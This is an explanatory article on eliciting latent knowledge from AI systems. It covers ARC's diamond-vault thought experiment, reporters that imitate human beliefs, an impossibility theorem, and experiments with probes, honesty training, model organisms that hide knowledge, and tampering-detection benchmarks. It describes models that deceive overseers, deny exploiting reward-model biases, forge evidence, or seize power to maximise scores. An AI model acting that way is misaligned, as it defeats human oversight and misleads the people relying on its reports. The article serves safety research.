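ARC wanted to use the predictor's internal calculations instead. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, those calculations must somehow reflect the fact that the picture will be false. So developers add a reporter, which shares the calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

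### Two reporters with the same score

Developers have to train the reporter on questions whose answers they know. For example, they could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. A direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true, would get a perfect score on these examples, but so would a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the same evidence would believe.

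| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody came | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and taped a photo over the lens | A photo of a diamond, with the tape visible | No | No |
| A thief took it and fed the camera a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

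The first three cases can appear in training because people know the right answers. The two reporters differ only in the last case, where people would be wrong. If a few such cases got into the training data by mistake, people would label them "yes", and the human simulator would score higher than the direct translator.

ARC describes the difference using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. It can be used to work out the probable values of unknown variables from known ones. Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and reports the matching value from the owner's net. The human simulator takes only the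 actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what the owner would conclude from them.

ARC thought it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed what happened and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer. But ARC wanted a training method that would work even if this hope turned out to be false. Researchers have since tested similar hopes on language models.

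### The builder and the breaker

ARC looked for such a method by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible case in which it would fail, including how the predictor works and which bad reporter would do just as well in training. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder has to propose another method.

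To win, the breaker needs an unambiguous case in which the model understands the question, gives a wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. ARC had no formal definition of "know", but some cases are clear without one. For example, a model that predicts the camera's picture correctly because it plans to install a fake diamond knows that the real one is gone.

ARC treated a single counterexample, however unlikely, as enough to reject a proposal. A method that fails this very strict standard might still work in every system that anyone builds. ARC used the standard because a method that works for AI at about human level could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano and colleagues also say that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to expect either that ELK will be easy in practice or that weaker AI systems, which people can still oversee,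 will help find a better method before it is needed.

### Better labels

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and labels the example correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer loses points.

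The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets the training examples right but will miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows about.

The builder can then give the operator AI assistants that extend what people know. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling might produce such assistants, and ARC assumes for the sake of argument that all three work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less computing than training one to explain it. A model that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, may need far less than one that also explains why each protein folds as it does. ARC wants honest reporting to add only a little to the computing needed for training, since otherwise developers may skip it. Within that limit, the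 predictor might use information that the operator and her assistants don't have. A reporter that imitates the assisted operator would again do perfectly in training and fail later.

If the breaker is right, a system trained only to predict could fool an overseer even if all her assistants were honest. This is a serious challenge to the other agendas, but it remains hypothetical because ARC called the gap in required computation plausible and had not measured it.

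### Penalties on the reporter

Another group of proposals penalizes features of the reporter rather than changing the labels. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. Penalizing size should therefore favour the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complicated, while the model of a person stays the same size.

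Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 5 million parameters. A translator for a predictor that reasons about solid objects might take 1 million, so the penalty would favour the translator. A translator for a predictor that reasons about atoms might take 20 million, and the penalty would favour the human simulator.

ARC found penalizing computing time more promising. The human simulator has to draw its conclusions from the video each time, but the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. Reusing it saves time only if the reasoning is hard. If the training questions are easy enough, imitating a person takes a fixed amount of computing, and translating from a huge predictor can take more. ARC could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would fix this problem.

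A refinement also penalizes the reporter for each part of the predictor's calculation that it uses. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that waits for the video should get a larger penalty than one that looks up the diamond directly. The breaker then imagines a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the robber may or may not take it. A bad reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or the owner will think so, which lets it finish sooner than an honest reporter and get a smaller penalty.

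People could also compare the reporter's answers across many similar cases. If it reports a clumsy theft but not a nearly identical skilful one, it is probably imitating people. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply, perhaps with less effort than honest translation would take. ARC considered this argument far from conclusive.

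### Concepts that don't match

The most ambitious proposal, imitative generalization, is meant to give people the predictor's understanding of the world. Developers search for the change to people's beliefs that would make those people's predictions most accurate. Ideally, this would teach people more about transistors without changing what they mean by "diamond". In the worst case, the most accurate model has no variable for diamonds, and people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was in the room.

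ARC calls this problem an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or a model uses to represent the world. In a simple case, an AI system represents only atoms while its owner thinks about solid objects. The system could also use higher-level concepts than people do. For example, it might predict the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants.

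ARC worried most about messier mismatches, in which the model's internal calculations don't resemble any human concept. Much of what happens inside a language model already looks like this. As models improve, it may become harder to tell whether their output reflects what they represent as true or only predicts what a person would say.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), says the core difficulty it discusses is the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report itself is more tentative about how much of ELK this covers, saying it could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

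A mismatch may also be easier to overcome than it sounds. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that renders the simulation as video. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its variables to people and objects might take only a few, because we could watch ourselves walking around in the video while the code ran. However, ARC had no general procedure for recognizing a correct match.

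### The 2022 prize

Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to propose solutions. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy that could be refuted only with a new counterexample could win $5,000, and a new and sufficiently promising idea could win $50,000. A post by one entrant, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, describes the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers it might hire.

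The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals in the first round, and that 8 of them won a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, which averaged about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one group of entries that aimed to detect a human simulator, meaning a reporter that imitates people. Such a reporter must include some model of a person, so developers could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalize the reporter if this turned out to be easy.

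This approach targets a real difference between the honest reporter and the bad one. But a bad reporter might store its model of a person in a scrambled form that the second model can't use. The approach could also wrongly penalize an honest reporter, because people are usually right, so knowing the truth helps predict what they will believe.

Other entries ran into counterexamples that ARC had already published, and the best of these entries received honourable mentions. ARC kept working on ELK, but its research moved towards mathematical explanations of how a model produces its outputs.

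### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues formally defined the problem and proved that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee a solution. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. The diagrams have separate kinds of variables for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward.

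For the vault, such a diagram could contain the following variables:

- $Y$ is whether the diamond is in the room.
- $O$ is what the agent observes, such as the video, which $Y$ influences.
- $D$ is the agent's answer to the question about the diamond.
- $E$ is what the evaluator believes the answer to be.
- $U$ is the reward, which is 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise.

No arrow goes directly from $Y$ to $U$ because the developers cannot see the diamond, so they cannot reward the agent for being right about it.

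An answer $y$ is honest if the agent considers it at least as likely as any other answer $\hat y$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid O) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat y \mid O) \quad \text{for every } \hat y$$

Here $\Pr_A$ is the probability according to the agent's model of the world. If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is gone, the honest answer is "gone", even if the diamond is there. A truthful answer must match the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty, if the evaluator could always tell which answers were true.

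Suppose instead that the evaluator makes predictable mistakes. In 5 of 100 training cases, a thief has swapped the diamond for glass, and the evaluator always believes it is real. An honest agent that notices every swap earns 95 points, while an agent that predicts her verdicts earns 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. They assume that the agent's answers affect only its reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent can't tell in advance which cases the evaluator will get wrong.

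The main theorem applies when an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation. In that case, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training may produce an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator in which the evaluator need not be a person.

Let $y^*$ be the most likely truth given what the agent observes. The proof compares an agent that wants $D = y^*$ with one that wants $D = E$.

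1. In training, the evaluator is always right, so $E = y^*$. The same answers achieve both goals.
2. Take an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation. It also gets a perfect score on the first goal throughout training.
3. The training method is indifferent between agents with perfect scores, so it may produce this one.
4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The agent gives her wrong answer, although its own model of the world points to a different one.

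The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. The theorem makes ARC's original counterexample precise and separates two difficulties that the 2021 report discussed together. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, yet the guarantee still fails. But the theorem shows only that training *may* produce a dishonest agent, not how likely that is.

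The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't quite establish this. Ordinary training uses only behaviour, but it might not be indifferent between two agents that behave identically in training, because a network may learn one of them more easily.

Developers therefore have two ways around the theorem. They can look inside the model, for example with interpretability tools that check whether an answer matches what the model represents. They can also look for training that favours the honest agent over an equally successful dishonest one, as ARC's penalties on size and computing time were meant to do. In principle, they could also extend training to every situation in which the evaluator might be wrong, but she would have to judge all those situations correctly, and ELK is meant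 for questions she can't judge.

### What a solution would do about proxies

ARC illustrates its larger plan with an AI system that learns to bake delicious cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. The system eventually becomes so capable that it launches a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. ARC instead proposes extracting what such a system would know without creating one that pursues high scores.

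People with AI assistants would use that knowledge to predict a plan's outcome. They would then ask the reporter plain questions, such as whether the people in that future are alive. They would score plans on whether people stay safe and keep the ability to decide what happens later, and use these scores to train a new system. ARC saw many possible problems in the other steps but thought ELK contained much of the difficulty.

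In the burglary example, before approving Policy C, the commissioner could ask whether next year's survey results will be genuine. If the reporter honestly answers no, she rejects the plan. The planning system then gains nothing by proposing even convincing forgeries.

She still might not learn how many burglaries to expect. The model has to represent the forgery to predict a survey that someone will fill with invented figures, but it may not need to represent the true number of burglaries. ARC's clearest cases of latent knowledge are facts that help the model do its original task, and a fact that never helped may not be in the model. Similarly, even an honest model can't give her a good forecast of what youth clubs will do to burglary in 2036 if it doesn't have one.

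Even if the answers are honest, the commissioner must still decide what to do with them. She might learn that Policy C would falsify the survey and choose it anyway because an election is coming. ARC left the complexity and incoherence of human values out of the problem to focus on plain facts.

Even a perfect scoring procedure would not guarantee a safe system. The new system might behave well throughout training because it expected to gain power later, then stop once people relied on it. ARC hoped that a penalty that could separate an honest reporter from a human simulator would also help here, since in both cases developers have to choose between two systems with the same training score.

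## Experiments on getting language models to report what they know

ARC's vault was a thought experiment, but researchers can test parts of the problem on language models, which sometimes give a wrong answer even though the right one can be found inside the network. Researchers have tried to read the right answer from the model's internal activity, to bring it out by training on imperfect labels or none, and to train the model to be honest about its own work. Each experiment needs an answer key so that researchers can check whether the method worked. The source of that key determines how far the result applies to a case like that of a police commissioner whose only survey is false.

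### Looking for truth inside the network

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Training a probe normally requires statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train one without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

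They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". The probe gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training looks for a probe that makes this loss small:

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

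The researchers checked the probes' answers against the published labels of ten datasets, which covered areas such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The researchers also put a series of wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the models. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe's accuracy did not fall. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this more interesting result depends on a single model.

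The loss also doesn't show which of the two groups of statements is true. Burns and colleagues used the labels to decide, though they describe a way to do this without labels in principle.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any property of a question, such as having an even number of words, a probe that answers "yes" with certainty when the question has it and "no" with certainty otherwise has a loss of exactly zero. So does a probe that reports what the police commissioner would confidently believe, since her beliefs can be consistent too.

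The proof does not show which of these probes training will find. To test this, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word and did no better than chance at identifying whether the review was positive. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copied. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One instruction-tuned model showed the effect clearly only when Alice stated her view several times.

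Alice's opinion is very close to what a human simulator would report. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem distinguishing a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it is simulating.

### Models that lie for Bob

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Alex Mallen and others built models whose mistakes they could predict. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly if the prompt names Alice, but if it names Bob, they make a systematic error, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The correct answers come from simple calculations or published labels.

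In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can check a model's easy answers while it behaves well, but must rely on the probe for hard answers when the model misbehaves. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe in the hardest test scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the first score to the second.

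On Alice's questions, a probe that detects whether a statement is true and a probe that predicts whether the model will call it true fit the labels equally well. The choice between them is like the choice between ARC's two reporters. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned to detect truth, but probes on later layers sometimes learned to predict the model's answer and repeated Bob's errors, so a developer has to choose the layer carefully.

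Contrast-consistent search had an advantage here because it rarely learned to copy the model's output. But it closed only 54% of the gap between Bob and Alice when trained on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when trained on all the questions. This drop removes much of the method's appeal, since the point of doing without labels was to train on questions that nobody can label.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than a person, as long as the two make different mistakes. They also describe a case their experiment doesn't cover, in which a model never relies on the truth when it answers and is right only because its method happens to agree with the truth wherever people can check. Alice's easy questions would then be a poor guide to what the model represents as true.

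### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers can also ignore the activations and hope that a capable model will learn the task correctly despite mistakes in its training labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the human overseer. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. The researchers trained one copy of a much larger model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy on correct labels.

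Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model would reach 90% with correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% with the small model's labels, it has recovered $15/30 = 50\%$ of the gap.

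That is roughly what happened when GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to favour confidence in the large model's own predictions, making it easier for the model to disagree with its teacher. This raised recovery to nearly 80%. But results were particularly poor for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF. No method worked consistently on all tasks.

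The gap recovered is an average, so it can be high even when a model still makes the errors that matter most. Suppose the commissioner labels survey records as genuine or false. She makes careless mistakes on 10% of them, and forgeries fool her on another 2%, so she is right 88% of the time. A model that corrects all her careless mistakes but accepts the forgeries that fooled her is right 98% of the time. If the ceiling is 100%, the model has recovered $10/12$, or 83%, of the gap.

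Her mistakes about forgeries, unlike her careless ones, follow a pattern that a capable model could learn. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may make this problem look too easy. Their large models may not have already had a representation of how a small model goes wrong, while future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. The large models had also read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, and knowledge beyond what people can do may be harder to bring out.

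*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that the teacher has to be fairly accurate to begin with, and that a student trained too much on the teacher's labels learns the teacher's errors.

### Training without a teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher as well. Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together well in the model's own estimation. It hides each label in turn, shows the model the others as examples, and measures how probable the model finds the hidden one. Each set of labels $D$ gets the score

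$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

where $P(D)$ is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Without the second term, the method could do well by giving every example the same label. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the result.

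These labels worked as well as the correct ones for checking mathematics solutions and for questions about common misconceptions. The researchers thought this looked too good to be true, so they reran the experiment from a file with no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

The most relevant test for a human simulator was to pick the man's post from pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Answers were checked against the bloggers' own statements about themselves. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model was right 80% of the time, the same accuracy it reached with correct labels. A model that reproduced the annotators' guesses would have scored about 60%.

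To show where the method fails, the researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When the model judged which of two poems was better, it matched this reader's preference no more often than chance, because nothing in its training connects good poetry with the sun. The method can only bring out a concept that the model already has and associates with the question. If the commissioner had an unusual view of what makes policing fair, the method would probably give her answers based on the usual view instead.

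*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that methods of this kind succeed when the original model's expectations already approximate the data well. A high score also doesn't show that the concept is truth, because labels for "what a well-informed person would believe" might fit together just as well.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model gave these scores, so in this case the standard for judging the assistants was itself a proxy.

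### Rewarding honesty directly

In its 2025 work on confessions, OpenAI rewarded models for being honest about their own answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a confession after its main answer, and the reward for honesty doesn't depend on how well the answer scored. The trained models missed little of their own misbehaviour. But a judge has to decide whether each confession is accurate, and if it can't tell, a model gets as much reward for confessing what the judge suspects as for confessing what it did.

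Split Personality Training puts the honest reviewer in a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The model answers with these weights off, so training the reviewer can't change those answers. Developers then switch the weights on, and the model reviews its answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews used for training. It could see hidden instructions that had led to the bad behaviour, much as the operator of ARC's vault could label attacks she had staged herself.

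Dietz and colleagues tested this on a copy of a model that Anthropic designed as an auditing exercise. The model exploits biases that a reward model supposedly has, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population in brackets, and it has learned to deny doing so. The biases are fictional, so the researchers know which answers exploit them.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
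|---|---|---|---|
| The model before honesty training | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest reviewer | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares 96% accuracy with a figure near 0% from Anthropic. But the 96% is an average over biased and clean answers, and on that measure the untrained model scores 50% by passing every answer. The ordinary Llama model is a better comparison, because it judges the answers without knowing the biases. Half of the test answers were biased, which is also unusual. If only 1 answer in 100 were biased, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about 560 of every 10,000 answers, and only 97 of those would be biased.

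The result is still impressive because the reviewer's written reviews often named the bias that the model had exploited. An outsider could not have known which bias that was, and none of the reviewer's training examples contained the biases. However, the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four prompts.

Evaluation-conditioned training tells the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached a description of the evaluator to every training example, then asked the model for answers suited to a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model will use its own idea of an ideal evaluator and so behave like a direct translator.

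In one experiment, a model learned from politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When the model was asked for unbiased writing, another AI model judged its writing even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before training on the slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

The second experiment used one-digit addition, where anyone can check the answer. The model judged a user's sum. If the sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it or $s$ for accepting it. The value of $s$ represented how easily the evaluator was swayed and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When the researchers described a strict evaluator, with $s = 0$, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to learn the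 pattern.

Honesty already earned more reward whenever $s$ was below 1, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. The commissioner would need her model to generalize much further, from evaluators who can spot some forgeries to one who can spot them all, and she couldn't give it a correctly graded example of a forgery that fools everyone.

### Do planted secrets resemble real ones?

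A model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. The name comes from the mice and flies that biologists study. These models differ in which part of their secret is artificial.

| Test | Where the knowledge came from | Why the model withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Ordinary training, then correct answers under Alice's name | Fine-tuning on Bob's errors |
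| Auditing exercise | Training on invented biases | Training to deny exploiting them |
| Secret-word game | Training on descriptions of the word | Training never to state the word |
| Hidden software flaws | Ordinary training | Training to report only flaws that a weaker model usually finds |

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built the secret-word model and recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its activations. That is encouraging, but a single word planted by a short round of training may be much easier to find than knowledge spread through a network. Mallen and colleagues doubt that their finding carries over to everything a model knows, because a network has limited space and can't keep every person's beliefs ready for use in every conversation.

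In October 2026, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues argued in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that many test models reveal hidden knowledge too easily. A test shows little about an elicitation method if a few questions are enough to get the answer, or if the method fails because the model has forgotten it. The researchers want a test model to retain the knowledge, withhold only what its overseer would fail to notice, and keep withholding it under pressure.

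The researchers used short pieces of code that each contained one known security flaw. An earlier kind of test model, which hides its ability unless it is given a password, disclosed 0.7% of the hard flaws when asked directly and 39.2% after ten rounds of prompting by another model. The new model disclosed none under any of the prompting methods, and at most 7.8% after brief further training. Its hidden reasoning still named the flaws about as often as the original model's did, so it had kept the knowledge.

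Longer training did get the model to disclose some of the flaws it had been hiding. After 512 steps on unrelated conversations, it disclosed 40% of the hard flaws, and training on the weaker model's answers worked faster. Finke and colleagues did not test methods that read activations. They also say that their model reasons as if it were following a rule, with no larger plan to mislead anyone. The model writes the secret out in its reasoning, where a monitor with access could read it, but a future model might not need to write it out.

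Censored models, which developers have trained not to disclose certain information, may be a more natural test. In a 2026 paper cited by Finke and colleagues, Helena Casademunt and others argue that these models are useful because they withhold real knowledge that nobody planted for an experiment. Using them avoids the worry that a recently planted, narrow secret is unusually easy to find. But a model that has learned to avoid a subject may differ from one that has learned to say what its judges believe, and researchers can grade a censored model's answers only if they already know the facts.

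### What a human simulator could still pass

Some of these results are evidence against the idea that models learn to be the simplest human simulator, one that repeats the beliefs of the people who labelled its training data. The model that identified male bloggers beat the human annotators by 20 points. Large models trained on a small model's labels corrected many of the small model's mistakes. So a model can learn to report things that its immediate judges would miss.

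But nearly all of these experiments use questions that somebody can answer, because the researchers need an answer key. ARC's breaker would object that a model could pass the same tests by simulating a better-informed person, such as a researcher who has seen the key. Harder questions don't rule this out as long as someone knows the answers.

The commissioner could test the model by secretly altering the survey in ten districts and asking which districts have false data. If the model names all ten, she has good reason to trust it about forgeries like hers. But a model that reports whatever a skilled investigator would find would also name all ten, and it would still call the survey genuine if Policy C's forgery were too good for any investigator to detect.

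## Detecting tampered measurements and anomalous reasoning

Before the police commissioner believes that burglaries have fallen, she mainly needs to know whether her AI system has tampered with the figures. She doesn't need it to report everything it knows. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues suggest in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) that detecting tampering may be notably easier than getting a model to reveal arbitrary hidden knowledge.

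### Why tampering may leave traces

Suppose the commissioner measures burglary through reports to the police, the household survey and insurance claims. She also has a trusted set of cases, which are the results of older, simpler policies that she understood well enough to rule out tampering.

A system that tries to falsify all three measurements may fail with one of them. If it doctors the reports and the survey but can't change the insurance claims, the figures will conflict. A system that does badly without tampering usually just produces three bad figures, so a conflict can be evidence of a failed attempt at tampering.

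Tampering that succeeds may also be detectable. The three figures could agree because there were fewer burglaries or because someone forged all three. A model that predicts the figures may represent these two causes differently, and a detector could look for that difference inside the model.

Roger and colleagues call this argument speculative. Some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. A detector may also confuse tampering by others with tampering by the AI system. If the system stops an outsider from falsifying the survey, for example, the detector may react much as if the system itself had tampered with it.

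### The vault as a computer program

To test detectors, the researchers turned ARC's story of the diamond in the vault into thousands of short Python programs. Each program begins with a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then change the list or the code around it. Finally, three checks find the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond".

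| What the program does | Shine | Hardness | Printed contents | Is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The protector adds shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond | Fail | Fail | Fail | No |
| The protector adds a hard rock, and the robber takes the diamond | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |
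| The same, but the protector also rewrites the other two checks | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

The first two programs are real positives because every check passes and the diamond is there. The last is a fake positive. The fourth resembles a failed attempt at tampering, and its checks disagree.

The trusted set has 5,000 programs that use only 29 simple types of action, none of which can produce a fake positive. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs that can also use 76 harder types. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and 15% pass some checks but fail others. A language model learns to predict the checks from the program's text. The researchers then try to turn the model into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones, without using labels that show which untrusted programs still contain the diamond.

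They built three other datasets with the same structure.

| Dataset | Measurements | Intended outcome | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI system in the story earns its target profit | The system forges the evidence for the auditor |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | The original text met a condition that calls for all three | Other conditions led to similar changes |
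| Function correctness | Whether a program passes 5 to 10 tests | The program is correct | A program that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

A detector can't easily succeed by looking for crime, because in some stories the AI system makes real money through hacking or forgery. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find and labelled whether the profit was real, so the dataset's ground-truth labels reflect GPT-4's judgment.

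### Scoring the detectors

The researchers measure a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a detector scores three real positives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake positives at 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a real positive with a fake one. The real one scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is $5/6$, or about 0.83.

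AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between genuine and suspicious, but the commissioner would have to choose one. On the vault programs, Roger and colleagues tried to set a threshold that would miss 5% of the fake positives by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, one for genuine positives and one for fakes. For their two best detectors, the resulting thresholds missed 3.8% and 3.5% of the fakes. They warn that real data may not divide so neatly into two groups.

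### What the detectors look for

Two simple methods served as baselines. One trains the model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that what it learns there carries over. The other trains it to predict the measurements in both sets, in the hope that it will be less confident when tampering produced the good result.

The most successful technique is to train a probe on the model's activations to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. These untrusted cases include failed attempts at tampering, so the probe may learn to recognize tampering in general. The commissioner could use past years in which the survey and the insurance claims conflicted as the untrusted cases.

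Another technique, the dirtiness probe, learns to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives. Its training labels don't identify which untrusted positives are fake, but it may give the fakes higher scores if they look less like the trusted ones. A third technique removes from the activations the direction that separates "every check passed" from everything else, then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that the remaining activations still contain information about the real outcome.

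The last technique, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the model to predict the individual checks in every case. It also trains the model to predict whether all the checks pass, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they do. The model should then learn to base this overall prediction on whether the diamond is present, without learning that tampering can also make all the checks pass.

The ceiling is the performance of a probe or model that learned from the true answers, which a real overseer would not have.

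| Dataset | Compared with the baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Four techniques did much better, including the tampering-evidence probe (0.93), the dirtiness probe (0.91) and exclusion fine-tuning (0.89) | The paper's accounts conflict |
| Generated stories | The tampering-evidence probe did best, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly | The ceiling was nearly perfect, and no technique came close |
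| Text properties | The tampering-evidence and dirtiness probes did better | No technique came close |
| Function correctness | No technique did better | A large gap remained |

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* says in one place that the four techniques perform close to the ceiling on the vault programs, and in another that they fall well short of it. Its summary says that the tampering-evidence probe is likely to be useful in practice but is not robust.

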